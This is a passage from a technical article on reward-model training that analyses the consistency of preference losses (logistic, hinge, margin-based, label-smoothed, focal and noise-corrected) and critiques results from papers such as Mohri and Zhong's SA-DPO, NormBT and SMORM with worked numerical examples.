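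A convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when its curve has a single, negative slope at a gap of zero. A kink at zero can break the property even if the loss always falls as the gap grows. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss that equals exp(−2Δ) for negative gaps and exp(−Δ) for positive ones. If 60% of raters prefer the second response, the expected loss is lowest at a gap of exactly zero, so minimising it leaves the two responses tied.

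### The bound for the log loss

Write θ for |2η − 1|, the cost of ordering a pair wrongly. For a convex, classification-calibrated loss, the smallest surrogate regret on a wrongly ordered pair is

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

The function ψ is convex, so the inequality survives averaging over pairs. For every model and every population of pairs, Bartlett and colleagues obtain

ψ(ranking regret) ≤ surrogate regret.

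They don't work out the log loss, but its bound follows from their formula. Here φ(0) is log 2 and H is the entropy, so ψ(θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a preference probability of (1 + θ)/2 and one of ½. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, puts this divergence at no less than twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The difference is θ/2, so ψ(θ) ≥ θ²/2, and therefore

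ranking regret ≤ √(2 × surrogate regret).

A surrogate regret of 0.02 thus limits the ranking regret to 0.2, and halving that limit requires a surrogate regret of 0.005. The bound is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose η is 0.6 on every pair and the model always scores the less preferred response very slightly higher. Its loss is about 0.693 and the best possible is 0.673, so the surrogate regret is only 0.02, but every pair is in the wrong order and the ranking regret is 0.2.

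The worst case occurs only when raters are almost evenly split on many pairs. Bartlett and colleagues prove a tighter bound for populations in which such pairs are rare. For example, if at least 70% of raters agree on every pair, each wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.082 to the surrogate regret for every 0.4 it adds to the ranking regret, so the ranking regret is at most about five times the surrogate regret. If the surrogate regret is 0.0002, the ranking regret is then at most about 0.001, compared with 0.02 in the worst case.

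### Correct order without correct probabilities

Agarwal notes that every strictly proper composite loss of the symmetric form φ(Δ) is classification-calibrated. Swapping the two responses turns η into 1 − η and reverses the sign of the best gap. At η = ½ the swap leaves η unchanged, so the best gap equals its own negative and must be zero. Since the link function is increasing, the best gap is positive when η is above ½ and negative when it is below.

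The converse fails. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated because its slope at zero is −1, but its best gap shows only which response is more popular. It even has a better guarantee than the log loss for ordering free pairs. Bartlett and colleagues find that ψ(θ) = θ for the hinge, so the ranking regret never exceeds the surrogate regret. A surrogate regret of 0.02 limits the ranking regret to 0.02, a tenth of the limit under the log loss. The hinge would seem the better choice for a developer who needs only the order.

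### One score per response

A reward model gives each response one score, so for responses A, B and C, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The hinge loss is lowest at a gap of 1 on every pair with a clear majority, but three responses can't all be 1 apart.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, showed that this conflict can spoil the ranking. They studied bipartite ranking, in which every item has some probability q of being good, and the aim is to score good items above bad ones. A pair enters the comparison only if one item turns out good and the other bad. The probability that the good one is the first is

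q₁(1 − q₂) / (q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths q/(1 − q), so the preferences in their setting always fit that model. But Gao and Zhou constructed three items for which minimizing the hinge loss gives two unequal ones the same score.

A similar example with responses uses true scores of 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C and 65% prefer A to C. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, one can compare the average hinge loss of different scores:

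| Scores for A, B and C | Average hinge loss |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.837 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.870 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.922 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 |

The first row has the lowest possible loss, yet the model gives B and C the same score, and more data would not separate them. Classification calibration is thus necessary for a consistent ranking but no longer sufficient.

The hinge loss fails because it has a corner at a gap of 1. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex loss is consistent in their setting if it is smooth, never rises as the gap grows, and slopes downwards at zero. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses meet these conditions, as does a hinge with a slightly rounded corner. Gao and Zhou also show that the ordinary hinge is consistent when labels have no noise, so that every item is certainly good or certainly bad.

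Another advantage of the logistic and exponential losses is that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, one set of scores can give every pair the gap that minimizes the expected loss. The bound for gaps chosen freely for each pair then also applies to gaps between scores. Gao and Zhou derive this bound for the logistic loss, with a constant of 2 instead of √2.

Agarwal shows that bipartite ranking does not require training on pairs. A developer can train on single items labelled good or bad, predict the probability q that each is good, and rank the items by these predictions. Two items end up in the wrong order only if their prediction errors together are at least as large as the difference between their true probabilities. Small errors can therefore only misorder items with nearly equal probabilities, which adds little to the ranking regret. To turn this into a bound, Agarwal defines strongly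 proper losses, whose regret is at least a fixed multiple of the squared error in the predicted probability. For these losses, which include the logistic, exponential, squared and squared hinge losses, the ranking regret is at most a constant times the square root of the loss's regret. In reward modelling, the result is relevant to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on single responses. It also shows why a loss that produces accurate probabilities also produces an accurate ranking.

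### Preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

The guarantees for the logistic loss depend on the assumption that log-odds are additive. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, dropped this assumption and found that consistency is hard to obtain. They considered search results, which users compare in response to a query, and counted the comparisons that a ranking contradicts. If majority preferences can form cycles, finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. A convex loss that can be minimised efficiently, as most can, therefore can't be consistent for all preferences unless P = NP.

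Duchi and colleagues then restricted attention to easy cases. Take the labels for A over B minus the labels for B over A, and call the difference A's lead over B. They required that, whenever A leads B and B leads C, A's lead over C be at least the sum of the other two leads. There are no cycles under this condition and the best ranking is obvious. They proved that convex losses on score gaps can still produce the wrong order. One of their examples works as follows for the logistic loss:

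| Pair | Share of all labels | Labels for the first response | Best gap with one score per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25% | 100% | 3.26 |
| B and C | 1% | 100% | −2.47 |
| A and C | 74% | 68% | 0.79 |

The majority order is A, B, C, but the fitted scores put C above B. A always beats B, so the loss is low only if B's score is far below A's. A beats C less often, so C's score must stay close to A's. The labels that favour B over C are too few to change this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's win rates against B and C would imply that C usually beats B, but here B usually beats C.

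The mistake has little effect on the population that supplied the labels. The correct order contradicts 24% of the labels and the fitted order contradicts 25%, so the ranking regret is only 0.01. The regret would be larger if a developer later used the scores mainly to choose between B and C, because the model always ranks that pair incorrectly.

Adding a margin to the loss doesn't prevent this failure. Duchi and colleagues proved that it also occurs with convex losses that require a minimum gap, including a gap that grows with the strength of the preference. They devised the example above for this proof, with the same margin on every pair. With a margin of 1, the logistic loss still puts C about 2.9 above B.

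Duchi and colleagues also proposed a loss that works under a different condition. It sums the loser's score minus the winner's over all labels and adds a penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. Minimizing it ranks responses by net wins, meaning wins minus losses. In the example, net wins are 0.51 for A, −0.24 for B and −0.27 for C, which gives the correct order. The loss is consistent exactly when the ranking by net wins agrees with the majority on every pair.

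Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, extended the negative results to a wider range of convex losses and suggested combining many users' comparisons for a query before fitting any scores. With enough comparisons, the combined data show the average preference on every pair, and consistent convex losses then exist. This approach suits a search engine, which receives the same query many times, but is harder to apply to typical reward-model data, in which each response appears in only one comparison.

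### Guarantees for a restricted class of models

All of these results compare a model with the best of all possible functions, but a developer searches only a class H, such as the functions that one network can represent with different weights. H-consistency gives the corresponding guarantee for H by bounding the gap between a model's ranking error and the lowest ranking error in H in terms of the same gap for the surrogate loss.

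Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, apply this idea to reward models and DPO. The bound they look for has the form

ranking regret within H + M ≤ Γ(surrogate regret within H + M_Φ),

where Γ is a non-decreasing function with Γ(0) = 0. The terms M and M_Φ are minimisability gaps. Each is the lowest average loss that a single model in H can reach, minus the average obtained by picking the best model in H separately for each pair. In the hinge example above, the best single set of scores has an average loss of 0.837. Choosing the best gap for each pair separately would give 0.804, so the minimisability gap is 0.033. The gap is zero when one model is best on every pair.

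Mohri and Zhong prove that no useful function Γ exists for a broad type of model class H. They assume that for any given pair of responses, some model in H orders it correctly, and that H contains the model that scores everything zero. They also assume that H is equicontinuous, by which they mean that for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a pair of responses on which every model in H has a gap smaller than ε. Two nearly synonymous answers might be such a pair.

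The proof uses a population that consists of this one pair, with raters who all prefer the second response. Some model in H orders the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is 0. The zero model ties the responses, and under the paper's convention this tie counts as a preference for the first response, so its ranking error is 1. Its surrogate loss is Φ(0), where Φ is the surrogate loss as a function of the gap in the raters' favour. No model in H can do better than Φ(ε), because no gap exceeds ε. With a single pair both minimisability gaps are zero, so the bound would require

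1 ≤ Γ(Φ(0) − Φ(ε)).

As ε shrinks, the difference in brackets goes to zero. For the logistic loss and ε = 0.01, it is already 0.005. Any Γ that is continuous at zero must therefore be at least 1 everywhere, so it gives no useful bound on the ranking regret, which can never exceed 1.

### How much the negative result rules out

The convention about ties makes the proof shorter but isn't essential. If ties counted as half an error, the proof could instead use a model with a gap of 0.01 in the wrong direction. Its surrogate regret would be 0.01 and its ranking regret would be 1.

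The theorem rules out a single Γ that works for every population, and its proof picks a new pair each time the tolerance shrinks. If the pair is fixed instead, and some model in H can reach a gap of 0.01 on it, then every model with a surrogate regret below 0.005 orders the pair correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the logistic loss is inconsistent on any particular population of pairs.

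The result also concerns regret, although the paper's abstract describes a surrogate loss that falls to zero while the ranking error stays high. That can't happen with the logistic loss. Every wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least log 2, so the ranking error is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. In the counterexample the loss itself stays near 0.69, and only its distance from the best in the class is small. A model with an average loss of 0.1 on new pairs orders at most 14% of them differently from the raters. (This simple bound is of little use when raters often disagree. If η is 0.69 on every pair, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.62, which limits the ranking error only to 0.89.)

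The counterexample also requires raters who agree completely about two responses that no model in H can distinguish. Mohri and Zhong show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the true reward function belongs to H, the minimisability gap of the logistic loss is zero, because one model gives the best reward difference on every pair. That model is also the best of all possible functions, so the square-root bound from Bartlett and colleagues' formula applies within H too. On a pair whose largest possible reward difference is 0.01, η is then at most σ(0.01) ≈ 0.5025, and ordering the pair wrongly adds only 0.005 to its expected ranking error.

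Finally, equicontinuity in this sense requires a limit on the size of the weights, because doubling the weights of a reward model's final layer doubles every gap. If H contains every multiple of its models and can order every pair correctly, the gap on any pair can be arbitrarily large, and the assumption fails. In practice, weight penalties and short training keep gaps small, so the theorem is relevant to networks under such limits. It doesn't cover networks with unlimited weights, which Mohri and Zhong discuss later in the same paper.

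For those networks, they prove that a logistic loss near zero implies a perfect ranking when there are finitely many pairs, raters are unanimous on each, and some setting of the weights orders all of them correctly. The loss can get that low because scaling up the correctly ordered scores drives it towards zero. With 10,000 equally common pairs, an average loss below 0.69/10,000 means that every pair is ranked correctly. The result does not cover pairs outside the population.

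### What a margin adds to the guarantee

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to keep gaps away from zero. They first consider a class in which every gap has a size of at least γ, and in which some model reaches exactly γ in either direction on each pair. A model that orders a pair wrongly then has a gap of −γ or worse. Suppose η is above one half. The expected loss of such a model is at least ηΦ(−γ) + (1 − η)Φ(γ), and the best model's is at most ηΦ(γ) + (1 − η)Φ(−γ). The difference between the two is

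(2η − 1)(Φ(−γ) − Φ(γ)).

The first factor is the ranking regret on the pair. For DPO's logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βu)), the second factor is exactly βγ. Averaging over pairs gives

ranking regret ≤ surrogate regret / (βγ),

with the minimisability gaps added on both sides as before. If β and γ are both 1, a surrogate regret of 0.02 limits the ranking regret to 0.02, as it does for the hinge with free gaps.

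Ordinary networks don't satisfy this condition because, as Mohri and Zhong point out, a continuous model that prefers the first response for some prompts and the second for others must have a gap of zero somewhere in between. The bound applies to discontinuous models, such as decision trees or networks with rounded outputs.

They therefore move the margin from the model into the loss, replacing Φ(u) with Φ(u − γ). A wrongly ordered pair then has a loss of at least Φ(−γ), which leads to the bound

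ranking regret ≤ surrogate regret / Φ(−γ) + A,

again with minimisability gaps. The extra term A is the margin approximation gap. It equals the lowest expected margin loss on each pair, divided by Φ(−γ), minus the lowest ranking error, averaged over pairs. For the exponential loss a margin changes nothing, since exp(−(u − γ)) is just exp(−u) times a constant.

A margin helps only if A is small, and disagreement among raters keeps it large. Mohri and Zhong don't evaluate A for divided raters, so these figures are a new calculation from their formula. For an unrestricted model and the logistic loss with β = 1, on a pair with η = 0.7 and a margin of 1, the expected margin loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.43, where it equals 1.105. Dividing by Φ(−1) ≈ 1.313 gives 0.841, and subtracting the lowest ranking error of 0.3 leaves A ≈ 0.54. The worst possible ranking regret on this pair is 0.4, so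 the bound is uninformative even if training is perfect. The square-root bound for the plain logistic loss has no such term, so it goes to zero with perfect training.

A larger margin helps only slightly; at γ = 5, A is about 0.39. For any convex loss and any margin, the average of Φ(u − γ) and Φ(−u − γ) is at least Φ(−γ), so A is at least the share of raters in the minority. The margin bound therefore cannot improve on the worst case for a pair where no more than two thirds of raters agree. Mohri and Zhong show that A vanishes for models with unlimited gaps, but they assume a ranking error of zero, which requires the raters to be unanimous.

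These calculations weaken the paper's claim that a margin is necessary and sufficient for consistency. The negative theorem doesn't show that training without a margin fails on a given population, and the positive one guarantees little when raters disagree. Duchi and colleagues' example, in which the ranking is still wrong with a uniform margin, is compatible with the new bound only because the bound's extra terms are large enough to allow that error.

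### Which loss suits a model with limited gaps

If a model's gaps can't exceed a limit K and the margin γ is larger than K, the margin loss can't reach zero even on unanimous pairs. Mohri and Zhong measure the shortfall by the ratio Φ(K − γ)/Φ(−γ), which they call the margin-capacity profile. A smaller ratio allows a tighter bound. With K = 1 and γ = 2, the ratio is 0.62 for the logistic loss, 0.44 for the squared hinge and 0.30 for the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³. They conclude that losses that rise steeply for wrong answers give better guarantees for limited models.

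That ranking of losses also depends on the raters being unanimous. For the pair with η = 0.7, a margin of 1 and no limit on the gap, the cubic hinge has a margin approximation gap of 0.58, slightly worse than the logistic loss at 0.54. A steep loss puts heavy weight on the 30% of labels that contradict the majority.

### Margins that depend on the responses

The same margin for every pair forces a model to separate responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong instead set the margin to τ·d, where d measures how different the two responses are and τ is a constant. The distance might be one minus the cosine similarity of two text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Applied to DPO, this gives structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), with the loss

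−log σ(β × log-ratio gap − τd).

Their guarantee for this approach has the same form as the bound for a fixed margin, but it applies to a version that divides each pair's loss by Φ(−τd), which the SA-DPO loss does not do. Mohri and Zhong argue that a varying margin avoids a constant that becomes very large when two responses are very similar. But for the logistic loss, that constant, 1/Φ(−γ), only rises to 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44 as the margin shrinks to zero. The approach is also in tension with the negative theorem, because SA-DPO has almost no margin on near-synonyms, the kind of pair the theorem uses as its counterexample.

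### The experiments

Mohri and Zhong first trained the open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 on 100 artificial pairs of almost identical responses. Over five runs, the final loss averaged 0.170 for DPO and 0.003 for SA-DPO. They interpret DPO's higher loss as stalling caused by a margin it imposes on synonyms, but plain DPO has no margin. The two losses also have different formulas, so the final gaps between paired responses are easier to compare. These were about 1.7 for DPO and 6.3 for SA-DPO. SA-DPO thus separated the near-identical responses much further, although it is meant to avoid creating false differences between them.

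A second experiment compared losses on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a margin of 1 and a small number of trainable weights. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO's squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. Mohri and Zhong don't state whether they measured accuracy on training pairs or new ones. A model could reach 99.7% on new pairs only if raters almost never disagreed, so these accuracies probably reflect how quickly each loss fitted its training labels. Fitting noisy labels closely can make a ranking worse.

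The most informative experiments tested Llama 3 on held-out preference pairs from UltraFeedback and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on held-out pairs from DPO-Mix-7k. The comparison included SimPO, an existing variant of DPO with no reference model and a fixed margin, set here to 0.7. Mohri and Zhong chose τ so that SA-DPO's margin also averaged 0.7. They split the test pairs at the median distance between responses. The table gives the average ranking accuracy over five runs.

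| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, less similar half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO was the most accurate in every row, usually by one or two percentage points, but it led DPO by 11 points on the most similar responses. That lead is hard to attribute directly to the margin, since SA-DPO's margin is smallest on those pairs and its loss is closest to DPO's. The improvement may come from what the model learned on other pairs.

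Mohri and Zhong also generated answers to 200 prompts with the Qwen models. PairRM, an automatic judge, ranked SA-DPO's answers above DPO's 58.5% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small.

These results support SA-DPO as a modest practical improvement, but they don't test the theorem that motivated it. Testing the theorem would require a model that ranks responses poorly even though its logistic loss is almost the lowest in its class. In the held-out tests, plain DPO ordered about three quarters of the less similar pairs correctly without any margin.

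## What do margins, label smoothing and other changes to the loss do?

Developers often modify the Bradley–Terry loss, usually to improve ranking accuracy or to make training less sensitive to bad labels. Most of these modifications also change the reward gap that minimises the expected loss on a pair. Converting gaps to probabilities with σ will then give the wrong estimate of how much raters agree, even after perfect training.

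### Margins

A margin m changes the loss on a pair that the first response won from −log σ(Δ) to −log σ(Δ − m). A gap of m now costs as much as a tie did before, so training pushes the two scores further apart. In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), raters marked each preference on a four-point scale, and the margin was larger when the rater saw a bigger difference. The aim was to make the model's scores differ more when the responses did. *SimPO* (2024), the DPO variant mentioned earlier, uses one margin for every pair. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for margins that vary, on the grounds that a model which ignores the distance between responses can overfit noisy data. (The previous section examined the claim that margins make a loss consistent.)

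For a fixed margin, the slopes of the loss at Δ and −Δ are −σ(m − Δ) and −σ(m + Δ). The formula for the inverse link therefore gives

η = σ(m + Δ) / (σ(m + Δ) + σ(m − Δ)).

This formula rises steadily from 0 to 1 as Δ grows, so the loss is still strictly proper when the formula is used as the link that converts gaps to probabilities. With η = 0.6 and m = 1, the gap that minimizes the expected loss is about 0.73. The formula converts that gap back to 0.60, whereas the sigmoid σ(0.73) gives 0.68.

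Larger margins make the misreading worse. With m = 5, the best gap for the same pair is 4.3, which σ converts to 99% agreement. The correct link is also hard to use at this margin, because it maps every gap between −3 and 3 to a probability between 0.47 and 0.53. With a large margin, the loss is close to a hinge with its corner at m, and the gaps that minimize a hinge loss don't distinguish a slim majority from a large one.

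*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents SimPO's margin m as a change to the choice model, in which the first response wins with probability σ(Δ − m). Taken literally, this means that with a margin of 1, two equally good responses would each win 27% of the time, leaving 46% unassigned. In the framework of Zhou and colleagues, that 46% would be raters who decline to choose. Ordinary preference data contain no such raters, so σ(Δ − m) doesn't describe how often the first response wins.

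With a margin, the loss also no longer matches the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the better response is preferred with probability 0.73 in each adjacent pair and 0.88 in the outer pair. With a margin of 1 and equal numbers of labels on each pair, no set of scores gives every pair the gap that minimizes its expected loss. The fitted scores, converted to probabilities with the correct link, give 0.72 for the adjacent pairs and 0.90 for the outer pair. The error is small, but more labels would not remove it.

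Margins that depend on the rating can make a reward model score the minority's choice higher. Suppose a strong preference carries a margin of 3 and a slight one carries none. If 45% of raters strongly prefer the first response and 55% slightly prefer the second, the expected loss is lowest when the first response's reward is about 0.96 higher. A developer may want to give weight to strong feelings in this way, but the reward gap no longer estimates what share of raters prefer each response.

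According to *Llama 2*, the margin made Meta's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final model ordered 80.7% of pairs correctly when raters had called one response significantly better, and 54.7% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Meta considered the pairs with a significantly better response more important for improving its chat model.

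### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture. The chosen response gets a weight of 1 − ε and the rejected one a weight of ε, so a pair that the first response won costs −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ). Because the losses for winning and losing differ by exactly Δ, this simplifies to

−log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

The extra term adds a small penalty to the loss, proportional to how far the winner's score exceeds the loser's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, say its purpose is to reduce overfitting by penalising overconfident predictions.

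On a pair with preference probability η, the best gap satisfies

σ(Δ) = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η).

With ε = 0.1, the fitted probability is 0.58 when η is 0.6, and 0.82 when η is 0.9. If every rater agrees, the fitted probability is 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2. Smoothing therefore removes the infinite gaps that motivated IPO. It preserves the order as long as ε is below one half, and a developer who knows ε can recover η as (σ(Δ) − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

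Label smoothing makes a model less overconfident on average, which can help its calibration, but it doesn't add information about which pairs are close and which are clear. If a network fits each training pair separately, and each pair has one label with a smoothed target of 0.9, the network predicts 0.9 for every winner, whether 55% or 99% of raters would have agreed.

### Flipped labels

Some labels are simply wrong, for example because a rater misread a response or clicked the wrong button. (A rater who sincerely holds the minority view is a different matter, since that disagreement is part of η.) If errors reverse each label with probability α, the recorded labels favour the first response with probability

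η_α = (1 − α)η + α(1 − η).

This is the formula for label smoothing with α in place of ε. Reid and Williamson prove that, in general, training on flipped labels has the same expected loss as training on clean labels with the penalties for the two outcomes mixed in proportions 1 − α and α. Label smoothing therefore has the same effect on the expected loss as flipping labels, so it can't correct for labels that are already flipped. If a tenth of labels are flipped and a developer also smooths with ε = 0.1, a pair with η = 0.9 has a recorded frequency of 0.82 and a fitted probability of about 0.76.

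A noise-corrected loss works in the other direction. If α is known, the developer can apply the log loss to α + (1 − 2α)σ(Δ), which is the model's prediction for the recorded label. The loss is lowest when this prediction matches η_α, and σ(Δ) then equals η. Another version corrects the loss itself, so that its average over flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels:

−log σ(Δ) − αΔ/(1 − 2α).

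With α = 0.1, the correction subtracts 0.125Δ, while label smoothing at the same rate adds 0.1Δ.

The subtracted term in the second version grows without limit, so on a pair with a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and a flexible network can overfit badly. The first version levels off at −log α, or 2.3 when α is 0.1, so a flipped label on an obvious pair has little influence. But it isn't convex, and a model that has a pair badly wrong is slow to correct it. Both versions also need a value for α from another source, because if 82% of labels on a pair favour the first response, η could be 0.9 with a tenth of labels flipped, or 0.82 with none.

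A loss that is robust to flips would avoid the need to know α, but Reid and Williamson conclude that no convex proper loss is robust. They call a loss robust to a flip rate α at a given η if some prediction minimises its expected value both with and without the flips. The ranking error is robust at every η, because flip rates below one half never turn a majority into a minority. Convex proper losses are all strictly proper, so their only best prediction is the recorded frequency, which flips change unless η is exactly one half.

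The probabilities are wrong here, but the best gap for each pair still has the right sign. Decisions that use a threshold other than 50% can therefore be wrong. Suppose a developer will adopt a new response style only if at least 70% of users prefer it. If 72% do and a tenth of the labels are flipped, the recorded share is 67.6% and the developer wrongly keeps the old style.

Strictly proper non-convex losses, such as the Savage loss, don't solve this problem because they are also lowest at the recorded frequency. The Savage loss has an advantage when the model can't choose every gap freely, because a few flipped labels can then spoil the order as well. Reid and Williamson describe Long and Servedio's example of a classification task that a weighted combination of simple rules solves perfectly. With even a little label noise, boosting with a convex loss learns a classifier with only 50% accuracy.

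### Focal losses and other weights

A focal loss gives more weight to examples that the model finds hard. *AdaJudge* (2026) applies the idea to preference pairs. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice, the main term of its loss is

−w (1 − p)^γ log p,

where w grows with the square root of the recorded preference strength and γ sets how sharply the weight falls on easy pairs. (The model also divides gaps by a constant τ before applying σ, so anyone converting them back has to do the same.)

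Focal loss gives more weight to labels the model finds hard to predict, but when raters disagree, such a label is often a minority vote. If γ is 2 and the model gives the first response a 90% chance of being preferred, a label that agrees gets a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and one that disagrees gets 0.9² = 0.81. The dissenting labels pull the prediction towards one half. For a pair where 75% of raters prefer the first response (η = 0.75), the expected loss is lowest at a prediction of only 0.60. This still ranks the responses correctly, but the loss isn't proper if σ is the link.

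The table shows the value of σ at the best gap for each loss, assuming a margin of 1, ε = 0.1, γ = 2 and no extra weights.

| Loss | η = 0.60 | η = 0.75 | η = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| With a margin | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| With label smoothing | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Focal | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The experiments in *AdaJudge* mainly test how the model combines information from different parts of a response, so they provide little evidence about the focal term's effect.

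A weight that depends only on the two responses multiplies the losses for both outcomes equally, so the best gap for any single pair still satisfies η = σ(Δ). Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) use such a weight in *When Distance Distracts*. They note that the size of a training step on a pair depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the two responses' feature vectors, and that in the final layer the gradient is exactly the product of the two. If two solutions to a coding problem are nearly identical but one has a fatal bug, the pair therefore receives a weak update even when the model has the order wrong. Their loss, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by this distance and multiplies it by a running average of the distance, which keeps the overall step size stable.

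### Comparisons between losses

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the plain loss, a margin, a margin used as a weight outside the logarithm, and label smoothing. They trained on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of open preference datasets, and tuned the learning rate for each baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared some of the same losses on other samples from that collection and took their baseline figures from an earlier paper. Both groups used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model orders pairs correctly in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives the average over the categories.

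| Comparison | Plain | Margin | Margin as weight | Label smoothing | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 80,000 pairs | 72.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, 80,000 pairs | 74.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 77.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 70.2 | – | 70.6 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 66.1 | – | 61.1 | – |

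(Xie and colleagues print an average of 75.24 for the plain loss with Llama, but their four category scores average 74.70.)

Margins helped in one paper and hurt in the other, and label smoothing improved the score in only one of four rows. The plain loss's score differed more between the two papers than it changed with a margin or smoothing. With the same Gemma model, it was four points higher in Xie and colleagues' experiment, on a fifth as many pairs. Training settings evidently matter more than either change to the loss. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also tried several losses meant to widen the gap between responses and found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss consistently did better.

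NormBT has produced the most consistent gains, although its inventors ran the tests. It beat the plain loss in all four combinations of two models and two datasets. The gain averaged about five points on reasoning, where paired responses are most alike. NormBT also raised the score of the label-smoothed Gemma model from 70.0 to 73.5. This fits Xie and colleagues' explanation that smoothing weakens updates that were already too small on similar pairs.

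RewardBench only tests whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order, not whether its predicted probabilities are correct. For every loss in the table except the rating-based ones, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is guaranteed to have the right sign, so the differences in accuracy must come from how training proceeds with limited data.

### Adding a regression term

Some datasets include ratings of individual responses for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues train a model, SMORM, on these ratings and on preference pairs at the same time. SMORM is one network with two linear output layers. One layer outputs a single score and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the other predicts the ratings and is trained with the squared error. The total loss is the sum of the two.

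The regression term doesn't contain the preference layer's weights, so it can affect that layer's scores only through the shared features. If the network is flexible enough, the best score gap on each pair is still log(η/(1 − η)). The ratings set an absolute level only for the second layer's outputs.

Zhang and colleagues offer two theoretical arguments for joint training. The more useful one is that if the same features suit both tasks, each dataset adds information about them, so both layers are estimated with a lower squared error than they would be alone. Lower error in the scores also limits the error in the predicted probabilities, because the slope of σ is never above ¼. If the gap between two scores is off by 0.4, the probability is off by at most 0.1. The argument assumes that the same features suit both tasks, but verbosity ratings might need different features from overall preference.

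The other argument is a theorem that a response's average predicted rating is at least c times its preference score minus a constant ε. Zhang and colleagues infer that a high preference score guarantees good quality on the separate attributes. But their assumptions keep both scores within fixed limits, and any two bounded quantities satisfy this inequality if ε is large enough. The theorem would be informative only if ε were small, and it doesn't guarantee that both scores rank two responses in the same order.

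The experiments are more persuasive. With Gemma 2B, the preference layer scored 72.8 on RewardBench after training on 400,000 pairs plus ratings, compared with 68.2 for the plain loss. With 40,000 pairs, the scores were 71.0 and 64.2. The rating layer's score also rose, from 66.0 to 79.9, with Mistral 7B and 40,000 pairs.

These comparisons give SMORM extra labels, so they don't show that the combined loss makes better use of the same data. In a test that partly separates the two effects, Zhang and colleagues trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs and used ratings only for responses that already appeared in those pairs. They then used each reward model to choose the best of up to 405 responses to prompts from another dataset, and a larger reward model judged the choices. SMORM did better than the plain model. Averaging the scores of two separate models trained on the same labels did worse than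 the plain model, which suggests that SMORM's gain came from the shared features.

### Training without pairs

Sun and colleagues ask whether reward modelling needs the Bradley–Terry loss at all. Their criterion is order consistency, the probability that the model's ordering agrees with the rater's label. This equals one minus the ranking error. They try to prove that a model that agrees with the labels also agrees with the true scores. If agreement with the labels is at least 1 − δε, and raters are highly accurate on all but a fraction κ of pairs, the model puts at least a fraction 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs in their true order.

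This bound is too weak for realistic labels. If 5% of labels are wrong, no model can match more than 95% of new ones, so δε is at least 0.05. The bound then guarantees the right order for at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The general idea doesn't depend on the bound, because on a pair where most raters choose the better response, the ordering that matches the most labels is the true one.

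Sun and colleagues derive a simpler method from order consistency. They label every winning response 1 and every losing response 0, train a classifier on individual responses rather than pairs, and use its log-odds as the reward. Any off-the-shelf classifier works, including decision trees, which are difficult to train on score gaps.

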